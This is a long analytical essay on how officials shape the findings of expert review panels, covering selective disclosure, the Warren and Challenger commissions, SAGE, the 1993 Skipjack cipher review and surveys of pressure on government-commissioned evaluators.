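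The effect of withholding a bad test result depends on how likely the panel thinks it is that officials have a result. Suppose a panel thinks a system is 60% likely to be safe, and officials who have a conclusive test result announce it only if it is good. If the panel is certain that they have a result, it can conclude from their silence that the system is unsafe. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that they have one, it expects silence in 70 out of 100 cases, 30 with a safe system and 40 with an unsafe one, so silence leaves a 43% chance of safety. If it thinks there is only a 10% chance that they have one, silence leaves a 57% chance of safety. A panel that endorses any system at least 50% likely to be safe would then endorse this one, including in the 4 cases out of 100 where officials know that it is unsafe. In this example, hiding a bad result works whenever the panel puts the chance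 that officials have a result below one in three.

Secrecy has the same effect even when the panel knows that a result exists. If classification rules prevent officials from showing some good results as well as bad ones, a refusal may have an innocent explanation. The panel then can't assume that a withheld result is bad, which is the assumption that would have forced officials to disclose it. Officials can exploit this by getting clearance to release the good results and leaving the bad ones classified.

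Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time for only some of the data. The salesman then presents the most favourable items. A rational buyer allows for this, since she knows that everything left out is no better than the worst item she saw, but she still learns less than she would from all the data. For example, suppose a department has 20 test results and the panel has time for five. A system with five good results and 15 bad ones would look the same as a system with 20 good ones. A short deadline therefore limits what the panel can learn, even if the panel knows that the department is showing only its best results.

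According to Hummel and colleagues, a briefer's loyalties can affect how much the briefer reveals only when the panel doesn't know what information the briefer has. In that case, a panel may learn more from someone whose aims are closer to its own, though an expert with different aims may still be more useful than a sympathetic source who knows little.

### Whether people discount one-sided evidence

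These theories assume that members reason perfectly. Experiments suggest that people adjust far too little for missing evidence, even when they know it is missing.

Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, gave 137 students short summaries of six legal disputes. Some students read both sides' arguments. Others read only the plaintiff's or only the defendant's, and the experimenters told them repeatedly that they were seeing one side. All the students then predicted how many of 20 jurors who had read both sides had voted for the plaintiff. Students who had read both sides predicted 11.3 votes on average, compared with 12.3 for those who had read only the plaintiff's arguments and 9.5 for those who had read only the defendant's.

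Students given only one side were also more confident than those given both. When asked for a range that was 90% likely to contain the true number of votes, they gave narrower ranges, averaging 10.4 votes compared with 11.1. A consistent story apparently feels more reliable than a contested one. The bias was largest when the two sides' arguments were strong and evenly matched, and governments often convene panels for that very reason.

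The gap grew when the researchers showed 203 students longer arguments on video, with actors playing the lawyers. Students who heard only the plaintiff's lawyer predicted an average of 12.6 votes, compared with 7.7 among those who heard only the defendant's. Oral briefings may therefore have more effect than written ones, although the videos also contained more argument than the summaries.

In a final experiment, 149 students each read one side's arguments, and half of them then rated whether the other side's were likely to be weaker or stronger. This reduced the gap between the two sides' readers from 7.1 votes to 2.7. On average, these students expected the missing arguments to be only slightly weaker than the ones they had read. The main problem therefore seems to have been that people didn't think about the missing side unless asked. A panel's chair could easily ask members to consider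 it.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested Milgrom's argument directly. One player saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to reveal it to a second player, who had to guess it. The first player earned more when the guess was high, and the guesser earned more when it was accurate. Players tended to reveal high numbers and hide low ones, as a real briefer might. Many guessers were not suspicious enough of silence. On average, the players who hid numbers correctly predicted how guessers would react, so they had good reason to expect to earn more by hiding them.

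Jin and colleagues found this shortfall when players did not get repeated feedback on their guesses. Government panels are usually in the same position, because they judge one system once and may not learn for decades what officials left out.

Panel members are experts, have weeks to think, and can ask questions, which could make them less biased than these subjects. But the students in the legal experiments also had advantages, because they knew there was another side and the missing arguments contained no new facts. A panel that receives a selective briefing may be missing facts it could not have guessed.

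### The Warren Commission

President Lyndon Johnson set up the Warren Commission in November 1963 to investigate the assassination of President Kennedy, and ten months later it concluded that Lee Harvey Oswald had acted alone. The commission had its own lawyers but relied on the FBI and the CIA for most of its investigation, even though it also needed to examine how both agencies had handled Oswald.

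Half a century later, CIA historian David Robarge found that John McCone, the agency's director during the inquiry, had not told the Warren Commission about years of CIA plots to kill Fidel Castro, some involving the mafia (UPI, 2015). Robarge called this a "benign cover-up". In his account, the agency's help was passive, reactive and selective, and McCone wanted to keep the commission focused on what the agency believed to be the truth, that Oswald had acted alone.

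Robarge's article is an unusually good source because he worked for the CIA, the agency he was criticising, and was writing for its classified in-house journal. The National Security Archive's *Studies in Intelligence* (2013), a collection of articles from the journal that was later updated to include his, explains that the CIA released some of them only after a former employee sued. It also notes that the articles are not official statements of the agency's views.

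Withholding could work in this case because the commission had no idea that there were any plots, and so couldn't treat the CIA's silence about them as bad news. The Independent points out that the commission therefore didn't know to ask whether Oswald had accomplices in Cuba or elsewhere. Later events suggest that the information would have prompted such questions. In the 1970s the Church Committee, a Senate inquiry, investigated the plots against foreign leaders, which led it to ask about possible links with Kennedy's death and about how the agencies had investigated the assassination.

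Allen Dulles, a member of the commission, had run the CIA when the plots began and probably could have told the other members about them. An insider on a panel is a safeguard against selective disclosure only if he is willing to speak. Richard Helms, the CIA's liaison with the commission, then ran the agency's covert operations. CIA's *Review Cruel and Shocking*, a review in the agency's journal of a book by Philip Shenon, notes that Shenon names Helms for not telling the commission about the plots.

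It is less clear who decided to withhold the information. According to IrishCentral, Robarge's report suggests that the White House may have told McCone to do so. If it did, the office that commissioned the inquiry also limited what the inquiry could find, and a more forthcoming CIA director would not have been enough to prevent that.

The commission also accepted weak answers to questions that it did ask. In a press clipping in the CIA's *Newspaper Articles on JFK Assassination*, Burt Griffin, a commission staff lawyer who later became a judge, recalls fingerprints that were not Oswald's on boxes in the room the shots came from. The FBI eventually said that they belonged to one of its own agents. "We accepted the answers we got," Griffin said, even though they were inadequate.

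None of this shows that the commission was wrong about Oswald. Robarge maintained that the withholding didn't undermine the lone-gunman conclusion, according to *Behind the CIA's 'Benign Cover-Up'* in JFK Facts, a newsletter critical of his leniency toward the agency. He may be right, since the evidence that Oswald fired the shots didn't come from the CIA. The omission casts more doubt on the commission's assurance that it had found no sign of a foreign conspiracy, because the commission had searched without knowing about an obvious motive. In *Hardway Written Testimony* (2025), Hardway, who investigated the assassination for the House of Representatives in the 1970s, alleges that the CIA obstructed every later inquiry as well.

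### The Challenger inquiry

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers, a former secretary of state, and NASA began to brief it. One member, the physicist Richard Feynman, visited engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California before the first meeting instead of waiting for the briefings. The engineers told him about problems with the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets.

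In the inquiry's best-known moment, two weeks after the accident, Feynman put a piece of O-ring rubber in iced water at a televised hearing and showed that it lost its spring. Donald Kutyna, an air force general on the commission, had prompted him to think about cold. Kutyna later said that Sally Ride, an astronaut who was also a member, had earlier given him a NASA document. Allan McDonald, an engineer at the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, spoke up uninvited at a closed session and told the commission that the company had advised against a cold launch. In both cases the crucial information came from insiders who bypassed the official presentation.

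Feynman also had three engineers and their manager at NASA's Marshall centre each write down the chance that an engine failure would destroy a shuttle flight, so that nobody could adjust an answer to fit the others. The engineers put it at around 1 in 200 or 1 in 300. The manager, after Feynman pressed him for a number, put it at 1 in 100,000.

In his appendix to the commission's report, Feynman wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from roughly 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. He pointed out that management's figure implied a shuttle could launch every day for 300 years with only one expected loss. As an independent check, he used a launch range safety officer's count of 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 25. He thought special care might improve this to slightly better than 1 in 100. The shuttle eventually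 flew 135 missions and lost two, or about 1 in 68, so a panel that relied on managers' briefings would have started from an estimate more than a thousand times too low.

Managers may have believed their own number, so it doesn't follow that they were hiding what they knew. The engineers also used evidence badly. On the night before the launch, Thiokol and NASA staff discussed whether cold made O-ring damage more likely, but they looked only at the temperatures of flights that had suffered damage, which showed no clear pattern. The commission later added the undamaged flights. Of 20 launches at 66°F or above, three had damage, while all four launches at 63°F or below did. Omitting the undamaged flights could mislead everyone on the call without anyone intending it.

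The framing of the discussion made matters worse. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, testified that it had turned into an attempt to prove the boosters would not work, when managers would normally have demanded proof that they would.

The Challenger commission had advantages that most panels lack. It had wreckage to examine, its hearings were partly public, and NASA could hardly deny that something had gone wrong. A panel judging a system that has not yet failed has to find the engineers' doubts without these advantages.

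### Political advisers at SAGE

The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) advises the British government during crises. In April 2020 The Guardian revealed that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, and Ben Warner, a data scientist who worked with him, had attended SAGE's meeting on 23 March, the day the prime minister announced the first Covid lockdown. Cummings had also attended other meetings. The public could not judge what effect their attendance had, because the government had not yet published SAGE's membership or minutes.

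The government replied that the two men were not members and had attended to understand the scientific discussion. Critics, including the former chief scientific adviser David King, objected that their presence compromised the group's independence. Bloomberg then reported, citing people involved, that Cummings had pressed the scientists at a meeting on 18 March to support faster action, which, if accurate, went beyond the role the government had described.

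The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, led by Heather Hallett, published its report on political decision-making in November 2025. It concluded that SAGE had provided high-quality advice at great speed, but that the government had limited the advice's usefulness by failing to state clear objectives. It recommended open recruitment of experts to SAGE. The inquiry also concluded that the government had locked down too late, and cited modelling in which a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave.

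By that standard, Cummings was pushing in the right direction. SAGE is therefore a useful test of whether officials' influence is always harmful. An adviser can improve a panel's advice and still make it less independent, and one who wanted to delay the lockdown would have had the same place at its meetings. A favourable judgment on the advice as a whole also can't show whether any scientist kept quiet on a particular day because the prime minister's adviser was listening.

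### The case for briefings

Keeping officials away from panels would be the wrong response to these cases, because outsiders who know a subject well may still know little about a particular system. An engineer who has never worked on the barrier might spend a month on a gate that the ministry no longer uses, or recommend a repair that would stop the other gates from closing. Officials can correct such errors in minutes, and for secret systems they may be the only people who can.

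Feynman's success also depended on a briefing from the engineers in California, who told him which parts had caused trouble. Without them he might have begun with the main engines or the fuel tank. He did well because he got briefings from people NASA's managers had not selected, and compared their answers with the managers'. The SAGE scientists needed the government to tell them more about its aims, because a group that doesn't know whether ministers want to slow an epidemic or stop it can't easily say which measures would work.

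The evidence on one-sided information also gives briefings some support. In the first experiment by Brenner and colleagues, students who read only neutral background misjudged the share of jurors' votes by an average of 21 percentage points. The average error was 22 points for students who read only the plaintiff's arguments, 18 for those who read only the defendant's, and 18 for those who read both. Hearing one side made students biased and overconfident, but not clearly less accurate than hearing no arguments. Adding the second side therefore mostly helped those who would otherwise have heard only from the plaintiff.

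## The 1993 review of the Skipjack cipher

In 1993 the US government asked five outsiders to evaluate Skipjack, a secret cipher. Their report explains in some detail how they worked. Five years later the government published the cipher, which let other cryptographers check the panel's verdict. Few reviews of secret systems have been checked this way.

### The Clipper plan

In 1992 AT&T announced a telephone device that would encrypt ordinary calls, scrambling them so that only someone with the right secret number, the key, could understand them. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, recalls that the government feared criminals would use the device to defeat wiretaps. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes codes as well as breaking them, hurriedly designed an alternative. The government persuaded AT&T to adopt it, partly by agreeing to buy a large number of the new devices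 at over $1,000 each.

On 16 April 1993, the White House announced a plan centred on the Clipper chip, which contained a secret NSA cipher called Skipjack. The chip would give users strong encryption but let the government decrypt their communications through key escrow, an arrangement in which third parties hold copies of keys and release them only under set conditions.

In a Clipper call, the two phones would first agree on a session key used only for that call. Each chip would then encrypt a copy of the session key with a second key, unique to that chip, and attach the chip's serial number. It would send this package, called the law enforcement access field, before the conversation. Police with authority to tap the line could decrypt the package's outer layer and read the serial number. They would take the number to two escrow agents, each of which held half of that chip's unique key.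 Police would need both halves to decrypt the session key and then the call.

The plan could therefore work only if Skipjack was strong, the access field was hard to disable, and the escrow agents kept millions of keys safe and released them only when the law allowed.

### Who the reviewers were and who briefed them

Cryptographers usually trust a cipher after many people have tried in public to break it and failed. Skipjack's design was secret, so the president promised that outside experts would see the details and report their findings publicly. Dorothy Denning, one of the reviewers, and Miles Smid, who managed the escrow programme, write in *Key Escrowing Today* that the government invited the experts "to help engender public trust" in the cipher's strength. A review with that purpose has a preferred answer from the start, though an honest government with a good cipher would also have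 ordered one.

The acting director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, invited the panel members. NIST was formally proposing the Clipper standard, but NSA had designed the technology. Sobel (1993), a lawyer for Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, which had obtained government records about the plan, argued that the records showed NSA was the driving force behind it. In either case, NSA supplied most of the information the panel had when it reviewed NSA's work.

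*Skipjack Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning et al., 1993) is the reviewers' own account. The five reviewers were Denning, a Georgetown University professor, Ernest Brickell of Sandia National Laboratories, Stephen Kent of BBN Communications, David Maher of AT&T and Walter Tuchman of Amperif. They do not say who else received a letter or whether anyone refused. All five held security clearances, which limited who could be chosen, and Kent already knew some of NSA's classified ciphers. Maher was still working on AT&T's Clipper telephone during the review, so his employer had a commercial interest in a favourable verdict, but also an interest in not selling a phone with a weak cipher.

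The reviewers first met from 21 to 23 June at a supercomputing centre run by the Institute for Defense Analyses. Skipjack's designer explained the cipher, the reason for each feature and the history of the design. The head of NSA's evaluation team described the agency's attempts to break the cipher and their results. Other NSA staff covered the access field, key generation and the chips' protection against reverse engineering. The reviewers then worked separately for about four weeks, met again from 19 to 21 July to draft their report, and issued it on 28 July.

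The five reviewers found NSA staff forthcoming with the information they requested. This counts in NSA's favour, but it covers only what the reviewers thought to ask for in a little over five weeks.

### What the panel tested for itself

NSA had started the formal design of Skipjack in 1987, and dozens of its people had tried to break the cipher, many for at least a year. The panel wrote that an evaluation on such a scale was not feasible in the time available, and that "we concentrated on reviewing NSA's design and evaluation process". Here the panel was open about moving from the object to the procedure, as described in the previous section. The procedure sounds thorough, but the panel's account of it seems to come largely from the people who ran it, and does not mention any inspection of the evaluators' working papers.

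The five also did some testing of their own. Brickell specified a set of tests, and Denning refined them using suggestions she had sought from Martin Hellman of Stanford University, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography. So officials did not control the choice of tests, but Denning ran them at NSA on one of its Cray supercomputers, and agency staff helped with the programming.

Most of the tests checked whether Skipjack's output looked random. In one, the reviewers picked eight of the cipher's 64 output bits, encrypted 10,000 random messages, and checked whether every pattern of those eight bits turned up about equally often. They set the threshold so that a perfectly random function would fail 1% of the time. Over 10,000 repetitions with different keys and bits, Skipjack failed 0.87% of the time. In another test, they turned each output into the next key and counted the steps before the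 sequence began to repeat, since an unusually short loop would suggest hidden structure. They did this thousands of times with small sets of keys, but only ten times with a set of 2⁴⁸ keys and once with a set of 2⁵⁶. They did not have time to test larger sets, including Skipjack's full set of 2⁸⁰ keys.

Such tests are good at detecting a clumsy design but much worse at detecting a deliberate trapdoor (a hidden weakness that lets its maker read the encrypted messages), because a competent designer would make sure the output still looked random.

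The panel examined Skipjack's internal structure more closely. Denning studied whether the cipher was vulnerable to differential cryptanalysis, which compares pairs of messages that differ in a known way and tracks how the difference spreads through the cipher. The panel concluded that this method could not find a key faster than trying every key. Kent compared Skipjack with the ciphers that NSA used for classified information, and the panel relied heavily on close help from Skipjack's designer for this comparison.

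Studying the design could not settle the suspicion that the chips on sale might contain a different cipher. Denning later told the committee behind the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) that the reviewers had compared the output of real Clipper chips with that of the software version they were studying, to confirm that the two were the same. An ordinary buyer could not repeat this comparison without a copy of the secret cipher.

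### The three conclusions

The panel reached three conclusions:

1. There was no significant risk that anyone would break Skipjack by trying every key in the next 30 to 40 years.
2. There was no significant risk that anyone could break it by a shortcut.
3. The cipher's internal structure had to stay classified to protect law enforcement and national security, but its strength did not depend on the secrecy.

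The second conclusion mattered most to the public and relied most heavily on NSA. The third combines a technical claim, that Skipjack would stay strong even if people knew how it worked, with a claim that is partly about policy, that the government must keep it secret. The panel properly tested the first claim by assuming in its analysis that an attacker knew the design. It gave the government's own reasons for secrecy, which were that publication would let people build devices that used Skipjack without a working access field and would reveal classified design techniques. The National Research Council doubted that publication would reveal much about strong ciphers, since triple-DES, a strong cipher that applies an older one three times, was already public.

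### The 36-year estimate

The panel showed the arithmetic behind its first conclusion, so any reader could check it. It compared Skipjack, which has an 80-bit key, with the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the 56-bit cipher the government had published for general use in the 1970s. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys to try, so the 24 extra bits make a full search 2²⁴ (nearly 17 million) times as long. If the cost of computing halves every 18 months, a full search for a Skipjack key would take 24 × 1.5 = 36 years to become as cheap as a full search for a DES key was in 1993.

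The 36-year estimate is a correct calculation of when breaking Skipjack would cost as much as breaking DES did in 1993. It shows that Skipjack would be safe for that long only if DES was too expensive to break in 1993. The panel's evidence for that was that nobody had demonstrated an ability to break DES, but a spy agency that could break it would have been unlikely to announce it.

In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found a DES key in 56 hours with a machine that cost under $250,000. The panel's own rule implies that computing cost about ten times as much in 1993, so a similar machine would have cost perhaps $2.5 million then. A government or a large company could easily have afforded that, so DES was a poor benchmark.

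By the same rule, a comparable machine for Skipjack would cost about $2.5 million in 2029. An attacker willing to spend a thousand times as much could have had one around 2014, about 15 years earlier. The panel itself described a hypothetical $1.2 billion machine that would try every Skipjack key in a year, using faster and cheaper chips than existed at the time. The panel's figures therefore supported about 20 years of safety against the richest attackers and 36 against the rest.

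The mistake probably did little practical harm, because the standard covered unclassified information and few phone calls from 1993 would have been worth billions of dollars to anyone two decades later. Still, the panel's weakest reasoning was in the part that outsiders could check, and they had to take the panel's word for the second conclusion.

### How the verdict on the cipher held up

NSA declassified and published Skipjack in 1998, after the government had abandoned Clipper. Cryptographers independent of the agency could then test the cipher themselves, and they began attacking it immediately.

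Skipjack scrambles each block of data in 32 rounds. Within a year of the cipher's declassification in 1998, Eli Biham, Alex Biryukov and Adi Shamir found an attack on a version with 31 rounds. They used a new variant of differential cryptanalysis, which looks for differences that can never occur and rules out any key that would produce one. Their attack was only slightly faster than trying every key, and it did not work on the full cipher.

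Most designers would want a margin of more than one round in 32, and readers of the 1993 report would not have guessed that it was so thin. The panel can hardly be faulted, though, for missing a technique that nobody had yet published. No practical attack on the full cipher is publicly known, and nobody has shown that it contains a trapdoor. The panel's second conclusion, that no shortcut would break Skipjack, has therefore held up. So has the technical half of the third, since publishing the design did not lead to a break.

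The panel's finding was favourable to the government and, as far as anyone can tell, true. There was already good reason to expect it before the panel met, because NSA used the same cipher to protect the government's own communications and, with every key in escrow, had less need of a secret way in. A compliant panel would have given the same answer as an independent one, so sceptics in 1993 had little reason to change their minds. The public attacks of 1998 were much better evidence for the finding, because the people making them could choose their own methods and would have gained from finding a flaw.

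### What the finding did not cover

The panel recognised that a strong cipher would not make the whole system secure. It listed other parts that mattered, including the access field, the escrow agents' storage of keys and the handling of keys after police received them. Because some of these were still being designed, it left them for a final report.

The Commerce Department approved the Clipper standard in February 1994. NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) records that nearly all the comments from industry and individuals opposed it, though a campaign by the Electronic Frontier Foundation had gathered most of them. Fifteen industry organisations and 193 individuals objected to the secret cipher. NIST answered that independent experts had examined the cipher and that it had no trap doors or known weaknesses,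 a firmer claim than any the panel had made. USACM (1994), a report for a computing society by a group that Kent chaired and Denning belonged to, described the review more modestly, as "limited in scope" and done in a tight time frame.

NIST also applied the finding to a subject it did not cover. Many commenters complained that the government had not said who would hold the keys or under what procedures. NIST replied that those procedures were outside the scope of the standard, and that the strength of the cipher, along with the standard's other technical features and existing legal protections, gave enough assurance without them. But a strong cipher does not protect a caller whose key has leaked from an escrow agent.

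A flaw soon turned up in one of the parts that the panel had put off reviewing. NSA had given Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, a sample device and agreed that he could publish whatever he found. He himself chose to study how the system ensured that users sent a valid access field, and in the spring of 1994 he showed that this safeguard was weak. The New York Times (1994) reported that the flaw would not help an eavesdropper but could let two people hold a conversation that the police would be unable to unscramble.

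Blaze's work weakened the case for keeping Skipjack secret, though it did not affect the panel's verdict on the cipher. NIST had argued that secrecy would stop anyone from using the cipher without the escrow feature, but Blaze found a way around that feature without knowing how the cipher worked.

The flaw's practical importance was debatable. NIST (1994) replied that the system still met its basic design objective. Denning and Smid wrote that the method was too slow for live telephone calls and that later devices would include countermeasures. They may have been right about telephones, but a reviewer was again defending the system, now alongside the official in charge of it.

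The panel might have found the flaw itself if it had gone on to examine the access field, which NSA staff had described to it in June 1993. The promised final report does not seem to have appeared. Three years later, the National Research Council's study cited only the interim report in its account of the review. The delay was innocent at first, because there was no finished system to judge. *Report of the NIST Workshop on Key Escrow Encryption* (Oldehoeft, 1994) describes an escrow system still under construction in June 1994, with several evaluations yet to come. By then the escrow agents held keys for 17,000 chips. The government had its standard and a favourable finding to cite, so it had little reason to press the five reviewers for a second report that could only complicate matters.

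Clipper faded away over the next few years. Blaze believes it would have failed even without his discovery, because the growing store of keys would have been a very attractive target for thieves, and because Clipper required expensive hardware when software could encrypt calls for almost nothing. The panel had listed the safety of the stored keys as a topic for its final report.

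## Pressure on research questions, drafts and publication

Surveys give a rough idea of how often officials press evaluators for a convenient finding and at which step the pressure works, which single cases such as the Skipjack review can't show. But most of these surveys cover people who evaluate programmes under contract, not members of panels.

### The British survey

The LSE GV314 Group, in *Evaluation under contract. Government pressure and the production of policy research* (2014), surveyed British academics about research they had recently done for government departments. The group consisted of undergraduates and staff at the London School of Economics, led by Edward Page, a professor of public policy. They took academics' names from 215 reports that the government had commissioned since 2005 and added others from university websites. Of the 357 people they emailed, 204 (57%) replied.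 They also interviewed 22 researchers.

The group left out commercial consultants because none had answered its early approaches. Consultants may depend more on government contracts than professors do, so the survey may understate how often researchers give in to pressure. The group also coded the reports and found that 52% of those by academics were positive about the policy, compared with 58% of those by consultants and 62% of those by government's own researchers. These differences were too small to rule out chance.

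The group classified relationships by whether government puts pressure on researchers and whether researchers give in. It used the term "servitude" for cases where researchers give in to pressure, and "resistance" for cases where they withstand it. In "docility", researchers write what they think the department wants without being asked. In "collegiality", government applies no pressure and researchers do not write to please it.

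This scheme is hard to apply. A supportive report may mean that the researchers gave in to pressure or that the policy worked, and the survey did not separately measure whether it worked. Docility is especially hard to detect because it produces no emails or angry phone calls. The group reasoned that if docility were common, officials would have learned to trust experienced contractors and would leave them alone more often than newcomers. Among those with more than five contracts, 84% did not complain of too much contact with officials, compared with 71% of those on their first. The difference was not statistically significant, and it would be weak evidence in any case, since experienced researchers may need less supervision.

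### Who sets the questions

Forty-five percent of respondents said the department had known precisely which questions it wanted answered. Another 27% said they had set the questions themselves, and 26% said they had worked them out with officials. Respondents also said whether their final report supported the policy.

| What happened | Reports supporting the policy | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers set the questions | 23% | 43 |
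| Researchers and government set them together | 57% | 44 |
| Government set the questions | 50% | 80 |
| Officials asked for no substantial changes to the draft | 46% | 80 |
| Officials asked, and researchers compromised | 52% | 58 |
| Officials asked, and researchers made the changes | 15% | 13 |
| Officials asked, and researchers refused | 50% | 4 |

Reports were more than twice as likely to support the policy if government helped set the research questions. Chance alone would produce a gap this large in fewer than one in a thousand surveys.

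Some respondents described how early decisions could influence an evaluation's findings. One team was not allowed to compare the government's programme with a realistic control group, and concluded that the resulting answer was not worth having. Officials replaced another team's entire sample of case studies with one more likely to include people who sympathised with the policy. An interviewee recalled that the department had more or less announced at the start that the report was meant to show the programme was cost-effective.

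But other explanations could account for much of the gap. Departments may write precise questions for programmes they understand well and have planned carefully, and leave researchers free to explore areas where things are going badly. Academics who choose their own questions may also go looking for faults, in which case the gap arises as much because the 23% is too low as because the 50% is too high. If government control were the whole cause, support should be highest where government alone set the questions. Reports with jointly set questions were slightly more supportive, although a difference of seven points means little in groups of this size. A proper test would decide at random who writes the questions, but departments have little reason to agree to that.

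### Changes to drafts

Officials asked a third of the researchers for one or two substantial changes to their draft, and another 19% for more than two. The survey defined a substantial change as one that affected how readers would interpret a finding or how much weight they would give it. Of the researchers who received such a request, 74% compromised, 20% made the changes and 5% refused.

Respondents complained more about this stage than any other. In one case, an official demanded an extra analysis that he expected to make the programme look good, then wanted it removed when it did not. The researcher refused and received four or five calls and emails a day. The figures were eventually removed from the executive summary. Many others wrote that they had agreed to change wording but not substance.

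Yet requests for changes were not associated with more supportive reports. The group also combined three signs of pressure into one measure: government involvement in the questions, too much contact during the research, and requests to change the draft. Among the half of respondents who reported at least two of these, 50% wrote supportive reports, compared with about 42% of the rest, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.34). Page concluded that governments put pressure on researchers, but that this pressure makes little systematic difference to their conclusions once the questions are set.

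This is probably too reassuring, because officials have most reason to complain about critical drafts. Suppose 50 of 100 drafts support a policy and 50 criticise it. Officials ask for changes to 15 of the supportive drafts and 35 of the critical ones, and their pressure turns 20 of the critical ones into supportive reports. The final report is then supportive in 35 of the 50 cases that officials left alone and in 35 of the 50 they challenged. A survey of the final reports would find no difference between the two groups, even though pressure had reversed a fifth of the findings.

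The same problem may explain the odd figure of 15% (two of 13 reports) for researchers who simply made the changes. Their drafts may have been so critical that even the softened versions did not support the policy. A yes-or-no measure also misses the change when a report goes from damning to mildly critical.

The combined measure also has weaknesses. It mixes the question-setting stage, where the survey found a strong association, with two stages where it found none. With about 86 people in each half, the data are compatible with anything from 7 points less support under pressure to 23 points more. The result rules out a very large overall effect, but not one large enough to worry readers of these reports.

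Finally, all of this evidence comes from academics describing their own conduct. Their reputations depend on seeming independent, as the group acknowledged, so they had a motive to remember compromises as cosmetic. Comparing drafts with final reports would avoid this problem, but a survey that promised anonymity could hardly ask for the drafts.

### Surveys in other countries

American evaluators report similar pressure. De Graaf and Hertogh's *Policy research under pressure* cites an anonymous survey by Morris and Clark of American Evaluation Association members. Of 950 respondents, 42% had faced pressure to misrepresent findings, and 70% of those had faced it in more than one evaluation.

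Pleger, Sager and colleagues (2017), in *Are some countries more prone to pressure evaluators than others?*, compared surveys from the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland. In all four countries, the person who hired the evaluator tried to influence the work more often than anyone else did, according to Pleger and Sager's summary in Social Science Space, *Prone to Pressure* (2016). They report that 49% of members of the German evaluation society and 90% of members of the Swiss one were pressured repeatedly.

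The surveys asked different people different questions, so these percentages do not show which country's officials behave worst. The British figure is the most misleading. De Graaf and Hertogh write that only 17% of the British academics had experienced no pressure, but the LSE group's measure counted a department's help in setting the questions as pressure, though many researchers would call such help a normal part of a contract.

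Some influence also improves an evaluation. Pleger and Sager therefore developed a model with four types of influence, which *Don't you forget about me* (Schmidli, Pleger and Hadorn, 2023) used to survey American clients of evaluators. "Betterment" openly improves the work, and "support" does so more indirectly. "Distortion" openly damages the work, for example by asking the evaluator to cut a result short, and "undermining" does so indirectly, for example through proposed changes that cause delay. To tell good influence from bad, an evaluator asks whether clients know what they are doing, whether the consequences would lower the quality of the evaluation, and whether they would violate scientific standards. Sherman's suggestion that Shapland count how often offenders were reconvicted would pass the last two tests, even though he hoped for a favourable result.

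Schmidli and colleagues found that clients who were dissatisfied with an evaluation made more potentially destructive attempts to influence it. Experienced clients, and those who knew the profession's standards, more often exerted constructive influence. The researchers rightly call the study exploratory. They emailed more than 55,000 addresses and got 62 usable cases, and a client who bullies evaluators is unlikely to volunteer for a survey about it. An earlier Swiss survey found that clients often did not realise evaluators felt pressured, so some of the disagreement may come from officials who think they are correcting mistakes.

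### The Dutch justice ministry's research centre

Investigators of a scandal involving the WODC, the research centre of the Dutch justice ministry, could compare people's recollections with thousands of emails, a check that surveys lack. The WODC is part of the ministry but formally independent in its research. It publishes about 90 reports a year, most of them by outside researchers it hires.

In 2013 a WODC researcher clashed with the centre's director over an interim report on cannabis cafés. Ministry officials disputed the report's conclusions. She also objected to how officials tried to influence the award of another study. In March 2014 she put her complaint in a letter. She feared reprisals and wanted to stay anonymous, so her head of department placed the letter in her personnel file and took it no further. In 2016 she met the ministry's top civil servant, who addressed the director's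 treatment of staff but did not properly address her complaint about influence.

The television programme Nieuwsuur revealed the letter on 6 December 2017, though she had not given it to them. NL Times' *Dutch officials influence results of independent research* (2017) reported her allegation that the ministry had insisted on a finding that regulated cannabis growing was not feasible. DutchNews.nl's *Justice ministry manipulated studies into cannabis policy, says Nieuwsuur* quoted an email in which an official called one unwelcome conclusion "so politically sensitive". The justice minister, Ferd Grapperhaus, set up three inquiries.

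The inquiry into the researcher's complaint reported first. In *De melding terecht*, Verhulp, Nauta and Wind (2018) found that she had acted in good faith and on good grounds, and that the director and the top civil servant had not handled her complaint with proper care. The director then resigned (*Justice ministry research chief quits after report on whistleblower failings*, DutchNews.nl, 2018).

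Onderzoekscommissie WODC I's *Betrouwbaar onderzoek* ("Reliable research", 2018), on the drug studies, was less critical of the ministry. It judged all three studies honest, careful and reliable, but found misconduct in the study of cannabis and international law. Officials had improperly and unsuccessfully tried to influence which university won the contract. A ministry director had also asked whether he could get draft passages through a "back door", and a subordinate sent him the confidential text.

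One dispute in that study shows how much the research question can shape the findings. The ministry had asked whether United Nations drug treaties and European law left room for legal cannabis growing, but had not asked about human rights treaties. Near the end, an official wanted to delete a passage containing the term "harm reduction", because readers would otherwise dismiss the study and demand a new one that covered the subject. The chair of the study's steering committee objected that the minister had given the researchers a very restricted task, and that they should not suffer for it. He recalled that the committee had discussed whether a test against human rights treaties might have led to a quite different result. The researchers removed the term, a change they still considered sensible years later, but kept the passage explaining what they had not examined.

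The inquiry treated the official's request as improper, though the request had little effect on the report. It also found that the ministry had formulated the research questions carelessly, but it did not find that narrowing them was improper. It reasoned that a ministry that pays for policy research may decide what it wants to know. The study could therefore be reliable and still leave out the body of law most likely to change its answer.

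The remaining inquiry, Onderzoekscommissie WODC II's *Ongemakkelijk onderzoek* ("Uncomfortable research", 2019), looked at the centre as a whole. It described a recurring pattern in which some officials tried to influence studies, especially on politically sensitive subjects, and researchers usually resisted. The inquiry thought it likely that officials had improperly influenced at least a few studies, but found no sign that researchers had altered their work on a large scale.

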